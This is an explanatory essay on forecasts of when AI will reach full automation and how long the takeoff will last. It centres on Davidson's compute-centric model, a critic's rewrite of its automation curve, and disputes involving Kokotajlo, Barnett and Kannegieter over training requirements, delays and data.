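The commenter also suspected that funders wrongly treated the weights in Cotra's Bio Anchors report as a justified default. Bio Anchors combines several biological comparisons that give very different requirements, and the commenter saw the weight on each as an arbitrary choice that recent progress should have changed. The commenter also suspected that funders relied too much on Open Philanthropy's semi-informative priors report, which forecasts AGI from the record of other ambitious research efforts. The commenter thought AI had by then reached the level of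 the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, and that the report had completely failed to predict this.

Much of the discussion that followed was about bias. The first commenter expected funders to dismiss low estimates on the grounds that people go into AI safety because they already believe larger training runs will lead to AGI. Another commenter thought this was a legitimate reason to forecast later dates, because selection effects and bad habits of reasoning in the community might have misled safety researchers.

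One respondent agreed that such effects exist but argued that stronger ones push the rest of the world towards late dates. The respondent's reasons were that people don't want to sound like crackpots, that they like to appear sober and sceptical, and that many know little about the history of technology. The first commenter added that funders are also selected and tend to be generalists who favour economic arguments, so they may react too little to technical evidence.

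Each side can probably find real biases in the other, but nobody can derive a FLOP estimate from a list of biases. The reply that listed the pressures towards late dates made a similar point and recommended arguing about the question directly.

Kokotajlo had tried to start that argument with an essay, *Fun with +12 OOMs*. He had spent months changing the settings in the Bio Anchors spreadsheet to values he found more plausible, and concluded that his largest disagreement with Cotra was over the distribution of training requirements. The essay asks what people could build with 12 OOMs more computation than the largest training runs of the time. It gives five proposals, including OmegaStar, a vastly larger version of the game-playing system AlphaStar, and Crystal Nights, an enormous simulation of evolution. Kokotajlo wanted anyone who thought 12 OOMs would not be enough to explain why all five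 would fail.

The essay's question is similar to the one behind Davidson's median. GPT-3, the largest well-known language model when Kokotajlo wrote the essay, took about 3e23 FLOP to train, so 12 more OOMs would be 3e35 FLOP. Davidson's median is 1e36 FLOP, so his distribution gives a little under a 50% chance that this would be enough. Someone who finds OmegaStar convincing would put the chance much higher.

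Even then, getting to Kokotajlo's 3e29 takes another step. Someone who is nearly certain that 12 OOMs would be enough, but has no idea how many are necessary, might spread their probability evenly over the range. Their median would then be six OOMs above GPT-3, which is 3e29. Kokotajlo doesn't present this as his derivation, but it shows how confidence about very large training runs can lead to a low median. The even spread is the weak point, because OmegaStar might work with 12 extra OOMs and fail with six. Kokotajlo wanted people to debate whether the reasons for and against it would still apply to a version with only six.

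This seems a better way to argue about the requirement than comparing biases, because people can disagree about specific designs. But it can't settle the matter, since nobody could build any of the five systems when he proposed them.

### Barnett's 2 percent

A commenter also cited the 1e31 run in a dispute with Matthew Barnett, whose 2023 forecast gave transformative AI a 2 percent chance of arriving before 2030. The commenter pointed out that Davidson's run gave about a 28 percent chance of full automation by then, and asked where Barnett disagreed with the model.

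The training requirement could explain only a little of the difference. Barnett's estimate was centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. When another commenter criticised him for a figure of about 1e35, taken from a chart he had linked to, Barnett answered that the chart was an upper bound and that he had lowered his own estimate by a few OOMs. He counted the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as three OOMs of effective compute. GPT-4 took about 1e25 FLOP, so by his count transformative AI was another 2.3 such steps away.

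Barnett's main explanation was that Davidson's model leaves out coordinated delays, regulation, events such as war, and the chance that the model itself is wrong. He thought robots were unimpressive and unlikely to become extremely impressive in a few years. He argued that a delay of about four years from all these causes would produce a very different distribution.

He had also run the model with a training requirement of 1e33 FLOP. In that run, world output began growing by more than 30 percent a year in about 2032, and he added roughly four years for robots. This gave him a forecast of about 15 years without major delays or disasters. Once he allowed for delays and errors in the model, his median was 20 to 30 years.

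The commenter accepted that this explained most of the difference between the medians but not the factor of 14. Even if AI progressed wildly over the next seven years, there was at least a 20 percent chance that nothing would delay it much. Combining this with the model's figure gives a minimum of

28% × 20% ≈ 6%

The commenter also thought that a probability of 2 percent was too low given the uncertainty about the model, since a forecaster who might be wrong has little reason to be so confident that something won't happen.

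Barnett and the commenter disagreed about whether AI would need robots. Barnett had argued that if very good software arrived within four years, the AI workforce would still be small compared with the human one. The commenter replied that AI developers wouldn't spread their AIs evenly across the economy. Ten million AIs would add little to the world's labour, but they would far outnumber the people working in machine-learning research, which the commenter put at fewer than 100,000. The AIs could improve algorithms and help with chip design while existing factories switched to making AI chips. The commenter added that regulation might not slow this much, since it could happen inside a few companies, and that people could do any remaining physical work.

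Barnett conceded he should probably have given 3 to 6 percent. He had drawn his distribution with the sliders on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and had trouble combining a very low probability before 2027 with a rapid rise afterwards. He first changed the figure to 5 percent and later to 18 percent. He said the change to 18 percent mostly came from finding a better compromise with the sliders, and that the new curve gave an unrealistically high chance of arrival before 2027.

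Part of the gap between 28 and 2 percent came from a drawing tool, and most of the rest came from a disagreement about delays, which Davidson's model doesn't try to forecast. Barnett's 18 percent reflects what he believed no better than his 2 percent does. His 3 to 6 percent is the better figure to compare with the model, and it is close to the minimum implied by the commenter's argument.

### Kokotajlo's forecast in 2026

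Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses its AI Futures Model instead of Davidson's. The first milestone in the AI Futures Model is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. This is a much narrower target than Davidson's full automation. Others still rerun Davidson's model, and *Takeoff speeds update* uses newer data to estimate full automation around 2030.

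In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He was also impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. His colleague Eli Lifland, using the same forecasting model, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

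The AI Futures Model still includes an amount of effective compute that developers have to reach. To set this requirement, Davidson starts from biological comparisons, while Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, infer the requirement for an Automated Coder from trends in existing AI. They originally used only time horizons, but in August they added the revenue of AI companies and "coding uplift", which is how much AI speeds up software engineers.

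The group's simplest version of the uplift method needs only three inputs. In Kokotajlo's median estimates, AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, and the uplift minus one doubles every five months. It therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives an Automated Coder in about May 2028, counting from August 2026. All three of his inputs are uncertain. For the current speedup, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives something like a lower bound of 1.04, based on a METR study, and reports that Anthropic's employees estimate it at 4 on average.

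Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before calculating the results, which made him somewhat more confident, though the forecasters acknowledge that they may have favoured inputs that confirmed their existing views. According to a reader's comment, his median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was then less than two and a half years away, or before about February 2029. These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the political delays that Barnett and his critic disagreed about.

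The whole dispute rests on treating training compute as a single number that determines what AI can do. The forecasters also write in the August update that this seems increasingly problematic. If they are right, neither 1e36 nor 3e29 has a very precise meaning.

The group moved to even earlier dates in November 2026, after a new METR report. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a commentary on the change, disagrees with the group and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 below 50 percent. The group's figure is evidently higher.

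Kokotajlo's public forecasts vary with the milestone. Sözcü reports that he sees about a 50 percent chance of superintelligence by 2029. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Kokotajlo expects it in 2027. In the same debate, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent Ege Erdil, who had given Davidson feedback on the takeoff report, put this chance at about 20 percent and gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

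## A user's rewrite of the automation curve in the model's code

Kokotajlo and Barnett changed the model's inputs but kept its equations. Another user, a critic whose account of the model gives a date of 2040 and a takeoff of 3.5 years, also edited the code. Epoch AI makes the code public, with a note that it is a work in progress and that people shouldn't look at it yet. The critic looked because making only the hardest tasks harder for AI had, oddly, moved wake-up (the point at which investment speeds up) about two and a half years earlier.

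### How the original rule works

The cause is the rule that produces the automation curve, which gives the effective compute AI needs to perform each share of cognitive tasks. In the playground, users choose the AGI training requirement and the effective FLOP gap, and the program calculates the rest of the curve from them. It first takes the seventh root of the gap, here called u. It then divides the AGI requirement by a different power of u for each share of tasks:

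| Share of tasks | AGI requirement divided by | Requirement 1e36, gap 1e4 | Requirement 1e39, gap 1e7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | u^4 | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | u^7 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | u^8.5 | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | u^9.5 | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 0% | u^10.5 | 10^30 | 10^28.5 |

The 0 percent row is the point where automation begins. Between the rows, the program draws straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

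The third column shows Davidson's best guess. In the last column, AGI takes a thousand times more compute to train and the gap is a thousand times wider, so AI still reaches 20 percent of tasks at 1e32 FLOP. But the levels below 20 percent are lower. The 5 percent level equals the 20 percent level divided by u^2.5, where u is about 3.7 for a gap of 1e4 and 10 for a gap of 1e7. Reaching 5 percent therefore takes 27 times less compute than reaching 20 percent in the third column, and 316 times less in the last.

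Wake-up happens at 6 percent, a fifth of the way from the 5 percent level to the 10 percent level. The rewrite therefore lowers the compute needed for wake-up from about 10^30.7 to 10^29.7 FLOP, or one order of magnitude (OOM). Effective compute in the best-guess run grows by about 0.4 OOMs a year before takeoff, so wake-up should come two and a half years earlier, as the critic found.

People could easily have a reason to make this change. The game-playing system AlphaStar has about as many parameters as the early language model GPT-1 (just under 120 million), but it took roughly 2e23 FLOP to train, compared with 1e19 for GPT-1. Someone might conclude that language models can handle the easiest fifth of the economy's tasks, but that the hardest tasks need enormous trial-and-error training runs like AlphaStar's. That is no reason to expect AI to write emails or translate documents any sooner.

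Wake-up can come earlier even if the 20 percent level becomes harder to reach. The critic raised Kokotajlo's requirement from 3e29 to 1e33 FLOP and his gap from 100 to 100,000. This raises the 20 percent level from 3e27 to 1e28 FLOP. But by the rule above, it lowers the 6 percent level from about 10^26.8 to 10^26.4 FLOP, so wake-up needs almost three times less compute.

Commenting on a draft of the critique, Davidson suggested in defence of the rule that if tasks are bunched closely together above 20 percent, they are probably bunched below it too. This is reasonable for someone who has no idea how uneven AI's abilities will be and wants one number to describe the unevenness, but it doesn't help someone whose evidence concerns only the hardest tasks.

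The critic points out that the rule also conflicts with Davidson's expectation that the distance from 1 to 20 percent is about as wide as the distance from 20 to 100 percent, or wider. In the code, the whole distance from 0 to 20 percent is only half the distance from 20 to 100 percent, or two OOMs in the best-guess run. When the critic changed the curve to match Davidson's view, his date moved forward by a little over two years.

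### The rewritten rule

The critic's replacement fixes the lower levels as fractions of the 20 percent level:

| Share of tasks | Effective compute needed | Requirement 1e39, gap 1e7 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | AGI requirement | 10^39 |
| 50% | 0.00508 × AGI requirement + 0.99492 × 20% level | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | AGI requirement ÷ gap | 10^32 |
| 10% | 0.13895 × 20% level | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 0.0372759 × 20% level | 10^30.6 |
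| 0% | 0.01 × 20% level | 10^30 |

The odd-looking constants make the new curve match the old one at Davidson's best guess. The two versions differ only when someone changes the gap, which in the new version doesn't move the levels below 20 percent as long as the 20 percent level stays fixed.

The match covers only the compute needed for training. The program uses the same function to calculate how much compute each AI needs to run, but the critic chose not to make the larger changes needed to match those figures too. This could cause small differences between the two versions.

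The rewrite also changes the middle of the curve. With a requirement of 1e39 and a gap of 1e7, the 50 percent level is 10^35 in the original and 10^36.7 in the new version, about 50 times higher. The larger number dominates an ordinary weighted average when the two are so far apart, so with any wide gap the new 50 percent level is about 2.3 OOMs below the AGI requirement. Placing half the tasks so close to the AGI requirement is also a substantive assumption, and the critic gives no evidence for it.

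The rewrite is meant to expose an assumption that playground users can't see or change. The critic doesn't claim that the new curve is right. Under it, learning that the hardest tasks are much further away doesn't change the expected spread of the easy ones, though Davidson's point about bunching suggests it should.

### Two stories run through both versions

The critic compares the two versions on two changes of mind, each starting from Davidson's best guess.

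In the first case, the final tasks turn out to need much larger training runs. The AGI requirement rises to 1e39 FLOP and the gap to 1e7, as in the tables above. In the second case, AI can perform 20 percent of tasks after a training run of about 1e32 FLOP, seven OOMs more than GPT-4, and then a new trick, something like chain-of-thought prompting, makes the remaining tasks easy. The AGI requirement falls to 1e32 FLOP and the gap shrinks to about 1. The review of the draft, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, had raised the same possibility as one the model couldn't represent.

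| Change of mind | Result | Original curve | Rewritten curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder final tasks | Wake-up | About 2.5 years earlier | Unchanged |
| | Takeoff duration | About 8.6 years | 11 years |
| Late algorithmic trick | Wake-up | 3 years later | Unchanged |
| | Full automation | A little over 1 year earlier | 3.4 years earlier |
| | Takeoff duration | Just over 9 months | About 0.1 years longer than the original |

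The critic gives no full-automation dates for the first story, but we can roughly estimate the delays by assuming that both versions started from the 3.5-year takeoff in the critic's account. The rewritten curve would then lengthen takeoff by seven and a half years without changing when it starts, so full automation would come about seven and a half years later. The original curve adds about five years to takeoff but also makes it start earlier, so it delays full automation by less than five years. Part of the difference between these delays comes from the higher 50 percent level, which is unrelated to the critic's complaint about easy tasks.

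The second story is a better argument against the original rule. With a gap of 1, u is also 1, so every level from 0 to 100 percent requires 1e32 FLOP, and AI can't automate any tasks until it can automate all of them. The 6 percent level rises by 1.3 OOMs, which at 0.4 OOMs a year accounts for the three-year delay in wake-up. Investors therefore hold back longer, and researchers get no early help from AI. As a result, making AGI 10,000 times easier to train brings it forward by little more than a year.

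Discovering a trick late shouldn't make earlier AI less useful. The rewritten curve fits that scenario better because AI still automates some easy tasks first and investment still speeds up on schedule. However, both versions apply the easier requirement from the start of the simulation, whereas a real discovery could come in any year or not at all.

### Whether a slower takeoff means earlier AGI

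The critic's larger complaint is about drawing conclusions about the real world from the model. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* presents several takeaways that Davidson thinks hold even for people who don't accept the framework. One is that, for a given difficulty of developing AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier, because AI that can help with research comes sooner.

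The critic agrees that this happens in the model when someone widens the gap and changes no other input. In the real world, though, whatever makes takeoff slow could also change the other inputs. The takeaway would be wrong if those changes delayed AGI by more than the early assistants brought it forward.

In the critic's example, businesses find it unexpectedly hard to fit AI into their work beyond the first 20 percent of tasks. This suggests three changes to the best-guess settings:

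| Input | Best guess | Changed value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective FLOP gap | 1e4 | 1e7 | AI gets stuck on tasks between 20 and 100 percent |
| ρ in research | −0.5 | −1.25 | Plentiful AI work makes up less well for scarce human work |
| Runtime trade-off | On | Off | Integration is costly, so buyers want only AI that is cheap to run |

The AGI requirement stays at 1e36, on the assumption that the original estimate already allowed for such obstacles at the end. With these settings, the ordinary playground gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI date, though the critic doesn't report how much later.

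(The last row also helps with the playground's default settings. The critic had to switch the runtime trade-off off, so it was evidently on in the preset they used. That probably explains why their account of the model gives 2040 when the best-guess run gives 2044.)

At ρ = −1.25, unlimited AI labour on half of all research tasks multiplies output by about 3.5, compared with eight at ρ = −0.5. Switching off the trade-off probably matters at least as much as lowering ρ. By the earlier estimates, widening the gap by three OOMs should bring AGI forward by roughly three to six years, while switching off the trade-off should delay it by about five. These two changes nearly cancel, and the lower ρ shifts the result towards a later date.

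The reason for switching off the trade-off is the weakest part of the example. The trade-off brings AGI forward mainly by letting developers automate their own research with computing power they already have. High running costs could well put off customers such as insurance companies or hospitals, but developers could automate their research without selling to them.

The general point holds without this example, because the model itself contains causes of slow takeoff that also delay AGI. If software research has lower returns, progress is slower both before and after the 20 percent mark, so takeoff lasts longer and AGI comes later even if the requirement stays the same. Slower growth in investment has the same effect. Davidson's takeaway is therefore true only when a wide gap causes the slow takeoff, and his short version omits this condition.

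However, the critic goes too far in the other direction by arguing that the takeaway holds only if the causes of slow takeoff and the causes of late AGI are independent. They say that without an argument for independence, the model can't support even a modest probability for the takeaway. Independence is sufficient but not necessary. By Davidson's rule of thumb, widening the gap enough to add two years to takeoff brings AGI forward by three. To reverse the result, the other effects of whatever widened the gap would have to delay AGI by more than three years. This could happen, but the critic shows only that some settings produce it, not that it is likely.

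### Whether a long takeoff requires very difficult AGI

Davidson's other disputed takeaway is that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. AI is already improving quickly and will probably improve faster once it can do 20 percent of tasks, so if ten years isn't enough to get from there to AGI, AGI must be far harder to develop than 20 percent AI. And 20 percent AI must be far harder to develop than the AI of early 2023, which, judging by its market value, probably couldn't automate even 1 percent of tasks. Together, these two gaps imply a very high compute requirement for AGI. When Davidson experimented with the model, he found it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years with a requirement below 1e38 FLOP.

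The second step matters more than it may seem to. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff. At exactly fivefold, ten years would cover seven OOMs:

log₁₀(5) × 10 ≈ 7 OOMs

An AGI requirement of 1e38 FLOP would then put 20 percent AI at 1e31, more than six OOMs above the largest training run of mid-2022. If 20 percent AI needed only 1e28, the same ten-year takeoff would end at 1e35, below Davidson's median requirement. Growth might well be faster in that case, because developers would have more room left to increase their share of the world's chips. But the conclusion depends on 20 percent AI being a long way off, and the critic notes that progress since the report has made this easier to dispute.

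Rewriting the automation curve also lengthens takeoff, from 8.6 years to 11 with a requirement of 1e39 and a gap of seven orders of magnitude. Some of Davidson's difficulty in reaching ten years therefore came from a rule that, by the critic's account, he chose partly for convenience. The result doesn't contradict Davidson, though, since 1e39 is a very high requirement by anyone's standard.

The critic's counterexample is a world in which early tasks are easy to automate, but later ones need high-quality data that nobody has. Investors lose patience and spending falls, so takeoff could last for decades even though AGI needs only a modest amount of computation. The model can't produce this future because it has no input for data, and after wake-up its investment grows at preset rates whether or not AI is making money. Failing to find a long takeoff in the playground is therefore not evidence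 against this kind of long takeoff.

Davidson has conceded much of this elsewhere. Answering another reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls the missing data costs a significant limitation and the missing profit incentives a significant weakness. He suggests that AI companies might struggle to capture the value they create. Even after many investors have recognized the technology's potential, companies might be unable to pay for training runs much above, say, $5 billion, which would make takeoff slower.

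Davidson also concedes that the model moves workers to new tasks the moment AI takes over their old ones. If AI automated the trucking industry, drivers would need time to find other work, and this delay would slow takeoff. He doesn't expect it to matter much, because most of the acceleration comes from AI research, where he expects AI to take over parts of jobs and seldom whole ones. That is a fair answer on trucking, but it doesn't address the data shortage the critic describes, which would slow AI research directly.

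The critic also suspects that Davidson's argument is circular, because its two steps can't support the model if they come from it, and the critic can't tell where else they come from. This seems unfair to the first step. Davidson cites measurements of past progress in algorithms and FLOP per dollar, along with market estimates of what AI was worth, and none of these depend on his simulation. The prediction that progress will get even faster does rest on assumptions about investment and automation that the model shares, and these assumptions fail in the critic's example.

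Davidson did not reply in the comments published under the critique. The critic credits him with another point, that many readers may never have thought about specific futures with long takeoffs and easy AGI. These readers have no considered view that the model could contradict, so they might learn from it. But the critic thinks they are also the most likely to adopt the model's assumptions without noticing.

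### Changing what the inputs mean

The critic objects for similar reasons to Davidson's suggestion of lowering ρ to allow for new kinds of work. Davidson adds that the AGI requirement should then cover the new tasks too.

This makes the requirement depend on the date. If AGI arrives in 2030, people will have had little time to invent new work, so the requirement will be close to the one for the tasks of 2020. If it arrives in 2060, AI may have to do many jobs that don't exist yet. A user must therefore already have some idea of the date the model is supposed to calculate in order to choose the input.

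The critic compares this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that relationships in past economic data may break down when a new policy changes how people behave. The takeoff model's relationships would have to hold even when the meaning of its inputs changes. The critic thinks nobody has given a reason to expect that they would, and that anyone who expects many new tasks should stop using the model.

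A user could handle the requirement's dependence on the date by guessing a date, choosing a requirement to match, running the model and repeating until the model's date matched the guess. This would make the answer consistent, but the user would still have to estimate how much training each decade's new jobs would add, and Davidson's report gives no method for doing so.

The critic also thinks it is too early to ask in which direction the model is biased, as Davidson does when he judges whether each factor he left out would make takeoff faster or slower. The critic compares this to predicting how many meals people will eat by multiplying their number of children by a random number, then worrying that the formula ignores hunger. Correcting for hunger would be pointless because the formula doesn't describe eating.

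The critic thinks better of Davidson's report than the comparison with the meal formula suggests. They think the report contains far more insight than the formula, and they give some weight to an adjusted version of its forecast. Davidson's model is also better grounded than the formula, because he fitted its research returns to past data. No such data exists for the automation curve, so correcting for bias makes more sense for the speed of research than for the order in which AI takes over the world's work.

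## Arguments for later dates and longer takeoffs

Trent Kannegieter argues in *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* that bad training data, AI that can't reason abstractly or a war over Taiwan could delay full automation, and that the model has no input for any of them. He presented the report to Davidson before posting it on the discussion forum LessWrong. Kannegieter accepts the model's central loop, in which investment, automation and research speed each other up, but gives five reasons why it might run more slowly than Davidson expects.

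| Argument | What it would change in the model | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training data gets worse or scarcer | Adds an input the model lacks | "Years", with no figure |
| Current AI can't reason abstractly | Raises the AGI training requirement, or makes it meaningless | Indefinite |
| Automation raises world output less than expected | Slows the growth of spending | No figure |
| Researchers duplicate more of each other's work | Lowers λ from 0.7 to 0.1 | 5 years |
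| China invades Taiwan | Interrupts hardware progress | 20 months |

Only the five-year figure comes from running the model. Others have also argued for later dates, mostly without running it. The critic who rewrote the automation curve found settings that give both a slower takeoff and later AGI, but published no date for them. One likely reason for the lack of reruns is that the playground has no settings for concerns about data or war.

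### More duplication in research

Kannegieter ran the best-guess preset with the parallelisation penalty, λ, at its default of 0.7 and got a full-automation date of 2040. Lowering λ to 0.1 moved the date to 2045. With λ at 0.1, a hundredfold increase in research effort makes progress only 1.6 times faster, compared with 25 times at 0.7.

Five years is a surprisingly short delay for such a large change. If the returns to research had stayed the same, long-run progress would have fallen to a seventh of its previous speed. The playground may therefore raise the returns automatically so that the model still fits past progress.

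The delay also depends on the other settings. A commenter got a two-year delay with the aggressive preset, which reaches full automation in 2027, and a three-year delay with their own preferred inputs. Kannegieter agreed that the five-year delay applies only to the best-guess preset, and added that the delay is longer with conservative inputs.

His evidence for such a low λ is a 2020 paper by Tamay Besiroglu, which the playground also cites. The paper estimates values between 0.02 and 0.13 for machine learning. Kannegieter also expects a lot of waste because inexperienced investors fund hopeless projects and rival companies and countries repeat each other's work. The commenter replied that this is true of many industries. Kannegieter partly agreed but still thought that AI hype attracts unusually many uninformed investors.

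Davidson replied that rising salaries can look like duplication. If a field's budget doubles but pay rises too, the number of researchers less than doubles, so progress per dollar falls even if nobody repeats any work. He had based his investment growth rates on how fast the number of people could grow, so he thinks part of the measured penalty doesn't apply. The quality of human researchers also tends to fall as a field expands, while extra copies of an AI are as good as the first.

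He also pointed out that AIs can work faster as well as in greater numbers. Suppose developers can run either 100 AIs at human speed or ten AIs at ten times human speed. If the penalty applies only to the number of AIs, the faster AIs make twice as much progress with λ at 0.7, and eight times as much with λ at 0.1. A severe penalty would then slow research before AGI but make running fewer, faster AIs much more valuable once AGI arrives. The commenter similarly objected that the model applies the penalty to all research input, even when AI makes the same researchers twice as fast.

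Another objection supports longer takeoffs whatever the value of λ. In a discussion published by Epoch AI, the economist Philip Trammell criticises growth models of the kind Davidson uses because they put no hard limit on how much parallel research can speed up progress. With λ at 0.5, for example, 10,000 times more effort makes progress 100 times faster, and adding more effort always increases the gain. Trammell thinks there must be a limit, since even an infinite number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. Such a limit would matter most near the end of takeoff, when the model's research effort rises fastest.

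### Data and abstract reasoning

Effective compute has no term for data. Kannegieter argues that the internet, which supplied much of the data behind modern AI, is filling with text written by AI. He cites experiments by Shumailov and colleagues in which models trained on such text lost the rarer parts of the original data. Paying people to write new examples may not solve this, because another study he cites estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for their tasks.

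Developers could also lose access to good data. Authors and image agencies have sued AI companies over copyright, and The New York Times has withdrawn its content from some training datasets. Kannegieter thinks professional groups might win similar restrictions, and considers American healthcare the most important case because it makes up 18 percent of US GDP.

Davidson agreed with the general direction of the argument, but thought synthetic data might eventually be better than random internet text. Kannegieter accepted that a breakthrough in synthetic data would help, provided the data stayed faithful to the real world. Neither estimated how much a shortage would delay AGI.

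The second argument is that perhaps no amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. Kannegieter thinks AI built on such algorithms can't extract a general rule from a few examples and apply it in a new setting. In one of the experiments he cites, models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" couldn't infer that B is A. In another, GPT-4 could predict the output of ordinary Python code but did badly when the researchers changed one rule of the language. He also cites François Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles on which the best program at the time scored 31 percent and people averaged 84 percent.

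The ARC result is out of date. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 percent on the benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1. The score doesn't show that larger training runs were enough, since developers also changed their methods. Kannegieter had expected researchers to solve the problem eventually, but the score makes it hard to use these puzzles as evidence for a long delay.

His point about reliability doesn't depend on the puzzles. A company may refuse to let AI do a job in which one strange error could kill someone, even if the AI usually does it well. This is partly a matter of deployment, which the model's milestones don't require, but Davidson counts a task only if organisations would find it profitable to use AI for it, and the cost of rare disasters could make it unprofitable. If the last tasks need far more reliable AI, the requirement for AGI rises but the requirement for 20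 percent automation doesn't, so full automation comes later and takeoff lasts longer.

### World output and Taiwan

Kannegieter thinks that automating half of all tasks might multiply world output by 1.5 instead of 2. One reason is that companies will accept AI that is worse than the people it replaces. In his example, a trader earns $100,000 a year and brings in $150,000 for a bank. A program that brings in $140,000 without a salary is more profitable, so the bank uses it even though revenue falls by $10,000.

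The economy as a whole loses only if the trader's next job produces less than $10,000 a year. The example therefore depends on Kannegieter's other claim, that many displaced workers end up in worse jobs or none at all. He cites a study of American telephone operators who lost their jobs to automation. A decade later, they were ten times as likely to be in lower-paying professions as operators whose exchanges had not automated.

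Davidson called his assumptions about output "aggressive and unrealistic" but doubted that they affected the results much. The Monte Carlo figures support him. Five years before full automation, world output is growing at about 8 percent a year, five points above its usual rate, which adds five points to the growth of training budgets. Effective compute grows at roughly 180 percent a year during the best-guess takeoff, so losing those five points would hardly matter. The contribution is larger in the last two years, but by then little of the takeoff remains to be slowed. Davidson did think that obstacles that delay wake-up could make a big difference.

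One argument for later dates is that China might invade Taiwan, the home of TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Kannegieter estimates that an invasion would delay AI by 20 months, the time other manufacturers would need to reach TSMC's current level. He cites an April 2023 survey in which scholars of international relations put the chance of an attack within a year at about 24 percent on average. No attack came in that year. He also cites a Metaculus forecast of a 40 percent chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035.

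At the growth rates in Davidson's simple calculation, a 20-month freeze in hardware would delay progress by less than 20 months, because software would keep improving. If FLOP per dollar stopped growing for 20 months, developers would lose about 0.18 OOMs, or five months of progress at 0.4 OOMs a year. If spending on chips stopped growing too, they would lose about ten months. A war could do more damage, for example by destroying factories that take years to replace. An invasion before takeoff would mainly delay the arrival date, while one during takeoff would also make the takeoff longer.

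### What Davidson left out

Davidson lists several omissions himself. Their effects on the date and on takeoff duration can differ:

| Omission | Full-automation date | Takeoff duration |
|---|---|---|
| Delay between developing and using AI | Later | Longer for capabilities, possibly shorter for AI's actual impact |
| Time for displaced workers to find new tasks | Later | Longer |
| Data and training environments | Later if they are scarce | Longer or shorter |
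| Investors' incentives | Later if AI earns too little, earlier if money arrives sooner | Longer if funding runs short during takeoff |

He adds about 30 percent to the duration for frictions like these, but publishes no matching correction to the date.

Delays in using AI postpone the arrival date because early systems start helping with research later. Their effect on takeoff duration depends on whether duration measures what AI could do or what people actually use it for. Suppose AI could do 20 percent of tasks in 2038 and all of them in 2043, but adoption takes seven years for the weaker AI and three for the stronger one. Actual automation would then rise from 20 to 100 percent in one year, from 2045 to 2046, instead of five.

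On balance, Davidson expects the use of AI to spread more slowly than its capabilities grow, as long as AI does what people want. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent to doing more than 95 percent. New technologies usually take decades to affect economic growth, workers and companies will resist being replaced, and people will be reluctant to hand over important decisions. But AI companies might keep their best systems for their own research and release them only once they are superhuman, which would make the change in the wider economy very sudden.

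In reply to a question about unemployment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Davidson conceded that displaced workers in the model find new tasks at once. Under this assumption, unlimited AI labour raises output eightfold when half the tasks are automated. If displaced workers didn't move to the remaining tasks, the work done on each of those tasks wouldn't increase, and output would rise only fourfold.

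The same reader asked whether falling prices would weaken the incentive to automate. Davidson answered that the model already includes this effect. In his example, AI increases the supply of therapists a hundredfold, the price of therapy falls, and the value of the industry rises by much less than a hundredfold.

At his preferred ρ of −0.5, the therapy industry would shrink to a tenth of its former value, even though customers would get 100 times as much therapy. In this kind of production function, spending on a small task is proportional to its output raised to the power ρ, and 100^(−0.5) is 0.1. An AI company could therefore create enormous benefits and still struggle to pay for its next training run. The model leaves out this problem because its investment grows at preset rates.

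Epoch AI has since built GATE, a model that represents the link between AI's earnings and investment more directly. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thinks it represents how people make money from automation and spend it on new chip factories better than earlier models do, including Davidson's. Such a model could give an earlier or later date, depending on how much of AI's value companies capture.

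The effect of a data shortage is also uncertain. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might have a gap that developers could cross with either more computation or better data. The supply of good data hasn't been doubling every one to three years, as computing power has, so a shortage could slow takeoff. But if a shortage held AI back for years and someone then solved it suddenly, full automation would come late and takeoff would be short.

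### The growth model

The forum reader also doubted the semi-endogenous growth model that Davidson uses to turn research spending into progress. Such models usually assume that population grows exponentially, and the reader thought there was little evidence for them. If the reader is right, the models' forecasts would be weak evidence about AI.

Davidson defended the model as the best available way to predict progress from research spending. He thought the two critical papers the reader cited mostly didn't apply to it. One was about an older theory in which a policy change can raise growth permanently, and the other was about poorer countries catching up with richer ones, which Davidson's kind of model isn't meant to explain.

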